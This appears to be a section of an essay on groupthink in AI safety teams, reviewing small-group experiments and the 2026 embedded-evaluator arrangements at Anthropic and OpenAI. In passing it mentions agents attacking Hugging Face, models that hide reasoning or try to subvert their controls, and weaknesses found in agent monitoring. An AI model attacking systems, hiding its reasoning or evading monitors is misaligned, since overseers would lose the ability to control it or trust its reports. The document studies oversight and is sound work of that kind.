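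Later researchers confirmed only part of his theory of groupthink. In a 1977 experiment, Matie Flowers had some group leaders push their own solution and others encourage discussion. Groups with the more open leaders proposed more solutions and used more of the available facts, but whether the members already knew one another made little difference. In 1992, Philip Tetlock and colleagues rated historians' accounts of political decisions and found that poor procedures predicted the symptoms of groupthink, while close ties between members did not. This evidence suggests that, for a safety team of friends who share a strong belief, a manager who announces the answer at the start of a meeting is a greater risk than the friendship.

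In experiments published in 2001, Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues tested whether a group can get the benefits of dissent by assigning someone to disagree. Groups produced more and better ideas when a member sincerely held a minority view than when someone played devil's advocate. Listening to a devil's advocate could even lead people to think of extra reasons for what they already believed, perhaps because they felt they had considered the other side.

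An assigned critic can still be better than none. In 1986 David Schweiger and colleagues compared groups that used a devil's advocate with groups that sought consensus. Those with an advocate made better recommendations, though the consensus groups enjoyed the work more. A manager may prefer consensus because the team seems happier, even though its recommendations are worse.

The most direct evidence on missed objections comes from experiments in which group members hold different information. Garold Stasser and William Titus (1985) had groups of four students choose between three candidates for student president. When everyone had all the facts, 83 percent of groups chose the best candidate. When the experimenters divided that candidate's good points among the members, so that nobody could see how strong he was, fewer than a quarter chose him. The members spent their time discussing what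 they all already knew.

In 2012, Li Lu and colleagues combined 65 studies of this kind, covering 3,189 groups. Groups with divided information were about eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups in which every member had all the information. Adding Ruth to a team of alignment researchers may therefore achieve little by itself. She might mention that criminals often bribe an employee instead of breaking a system's defences, and the team might acknowledge this briefly, then spend 40 minutes discussing a paper that everyone else has read.

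Real disagreement helps counter a narrow outlook. Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006) gave 135 groups of three a hiring problem in which the relevant information was divided among the members. Groups whose members all started with the same wrong preference almost never solved it. Groups that started out disagreeing did better, even when every member's initial preference was wrong, mainly because they discussed the problem more intensively. Having one dissenter helped about as much as having three members with different preferences. A sceptic on a safety team could therefore be useful even if her colleagues are right about how high catastrophic risk is.

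These laboratory tasks usually last an hour or so, and the experimenters know the right answer. Safety researchers work together for years on questions nobody has answered, and they can look up missing facts or run another test. That gives them more chances to correct a mistake. But a researcher who disagrees may be contradicting the person who decides her promotion, a risk that a student disagreeing with three strangers doesn't face. The laboratory results are a reasonable guide to which habits help, but not to how large the effect would be at Anthropic or OpenAI.

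### Hiring sceptics, writing predictions and rotating staff

An employer can hire a few people who understand the case for catastrophic risk and reject it. Schulz-Hardt's group experiment suggests that one such person may be enough for a small team, provided that they say what they think and the manager makes time for it. The usual drawback is slower meetings, but such hires could also misuse what they learn. After three people from one forecasting organisation became involved in a new startup, the forum commenter casebash argued in *casebash's shortform* that such organisations benefit from staff with varied views, but only if the less worried ones don't use what they learn to profit from speeding AI up.

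Employers have reason to worry about confidential information, but hiring people who believe in extinction risk from AI offers limited protection. Leopold Aschenbrenner, for example, moved from safety research to investing in the AI boom. A contract and a reference check would probably protect the employer better than asking candidates about extinction risk.

The easiest remedy for weighing evidence too generously is to write down predictions. Before running an experiment, researchers record what result they expect, what result would count against their theory and how they will analyse the data. There is encouraging evidence from psychology, where some journals accept "registered reports", which they review before the researchers know the results. In 2021 Anne Scheel and colleagues found that 44 percent of these reports supported their first hypothesis, compared with 96 percent of ordinary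 papers. Some of the gap may arise because researchers use registered reports for riskier ideas, but 96 percent is implausibly high for a field that tests difficult hypotheses.

A safety team could predict in writing, for example, that a model will hide its reasoning in at least 1 of 500 test runs by March. If the model never does, the team should report that as prominently as it would have reported a correct prediction. The Forecasting Research Institute's experience with its 22 participants suggests that predictions about extinction by 2100 are no use for this. Each prediction might take an hour, and the team might be embarrassed later if it turns out to be wrong.

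Companies can also rotate people between safety and product teams. A product engineer knows how customers actually use a model, and a safety researcher who works with her for six months may discover harms that nobody had listed. Aimée Kane, Linda Argote and John Levine tested rotation in 2005 with small groups that made paper boats. Groups were more likely to adopt a newcomer's better method if they shared an identity with the newcomer. A rotated engineer may therefore have more influence if the company treats her as a full member of the safety team.

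Rotation takes more time than writing predictions, because each person has to learn an unfamiliar codebase. It also exposes safety researchers to product deadlines, which may make them more tolerant of rushed work. Anthropic could now check whether the product engineers it moved to security and related work in April 2026 reported kinds of problems that the permanent staff had missed. That would be better evidence than the experiment with paper boats.

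### Outside evaluators at Anthropic

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo wanted to become an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the argument is sound because testing a finished model won't reveal what it did during development.

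The gap was more in what companies let people examine than in what safety researchers had thought of. METR's *Updates* include a January 2025 post titled "AI models can be dangerous before public deployment", published a year and a half before the break-in.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six METR staff have desks and equipment at Anthropic and can use internal tools much as its own risk assessors do. Anthropic cannot veto the publication of METR's findings, but it can require redactions within categories of sensitive information set beforehand, and it decides which passages fall into them.

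METR's November assessment of how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks and included about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, explaining that it could help other developers move faster. For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a broader power than the one EconoTimes describes.

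Readers therefore can't look for innocent explanations of the redacted evidence and have to trust METR's judgement, which is a problem if they worry that METR shares Anthropic's assumptions. METR was at least able to disclose that the redactions affected its conclusions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

The number of redactions is a poor measure of an evaluator's freedom. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review, and Anthropic removed nothing. But they relied solely on a report that Anthropic gave them, so they had much less information that Anthropic might have wanted to hide.

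### Outside evaluators at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, 2026, announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask assessors to delay publication. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but thought the arrangements fell short of the employee-like access that Sam Altman had promised in September. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* also describes the nonprofit's own access as "not comparable" to an employee's.

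| Assessor at OpenAI | Subject | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert the controls on them, and whether anyone would notice | Six staff for four months, two public reports |
| Goodfire | What the inner workings of models reveal during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some published findings |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its priorities within the agreed access |
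| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work | Six weeks from early December, no published results on models that only OpenAI uses |

Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends. If the two disagree about access or redactions, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which will also receive the full report. Transluce will disclose which requests for access OpenAI refused, so readers will at least know what it wasn't allowed to examine.

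The rules on assessors talking to staff matter most for finding missed objections. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that employees "help you find your blind spots". She thought only two of the four assessors could really talk to employees, and none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

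Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. It can tell readers when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. The rule protects OpenAI from office gossip, but an engineer who knows about a gap in monitoring will have to trust that the company won't mind her mentioning it, and some engineers may not have that trust after the October dismissals.

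### Whether these evaluators widen the outlook

Evaluators that are independent of a company may still have close ties to the safety community. METR says its purpose is to study whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI systems, which is also what many people on safety teams fear most. Its founder and several of its researchers came from frontier companies, according to Transformer, and it has hired from funders and careers organisations linked to effective altruism.

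In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR had disclosed that some of its staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies". Gyges replies that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people she was auditing would have to withdraw. METR refuses money from AI companies but makes heavy free use of their models, and Gyges points out that this access is valuable. Anthropic can also end the arrangement whenever it likes, whereas a bank can't dismiss its regulator.

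Gyges, who wrote in September before Anthropic announced the terms, goes too far in treating METR's involvement as a sham. In March 2026, METR staff tested Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents and found several new weaknesses. In October METR reported that one of its employees, working with someone from Redwood Research, had done the same at OpenAI. The company's staff had missed these problems, and people who shared many of their beliefs found them in three weeks, so working for a different employer seems to be enough to notice some of the objections that staff miss.

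METR also seems to have weighed its evidence about Anthropic carefully, since it disclosed figures that an evaluator determined to alarm people would have left out. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, which fits the community's fears. But Bot Mutiny reports that METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 times, and that its estimate fell to 1.4 times when it included other developers' models.

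It is much less clear that these evaluators will make companies study more kinds of harm. OpenAI's four assessments all concern alignment, monitoring or the inner workings of models, so all four would probably miss a harm that nobody in the field thinks about.

Suppose an internal team misses 20 of 100 flaws, including 10 of a kind that nobody in the safety community looks for. An equally skilled evaluator from that community will miss the same 10 and perhaps 1 of the others, leaving about 11 undetected. A much less skilled outsider, who overlooks half of all flaws but shares none of the team's assumptions, would leave 10. Companies have good reason to hire the skilled evaluator first, but they should hire the second from outside the safety community.

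Anthropic has started to do this. It is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological threats, and the consulting firm Accenture, and it was in early talks with Hugging Face. Accenture's staff are less likely to have spent their early careers on the same online forums, but the firm makes money by helping clients adopt AI, which gives it a different reason to be reassuring. Hugging Face has been attacked by another company's agents. Its policy chief, Irene Solaiman, warned that evaluators need expertise suited to the system they assess, according to EconoTimes, so an unfamiliar outlook isn't enough to qualify them.

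A company that wants a wider outlook could let one outside evaluator choose what to investigate. It might give a hospital's safety officer or a fraud investigator two months, a technical assistant and permission to ask about anything, then publish the list of harms they thought the safety team had overlooked. Most of the list might be naive, but one good item would make the exercise worthwhile.
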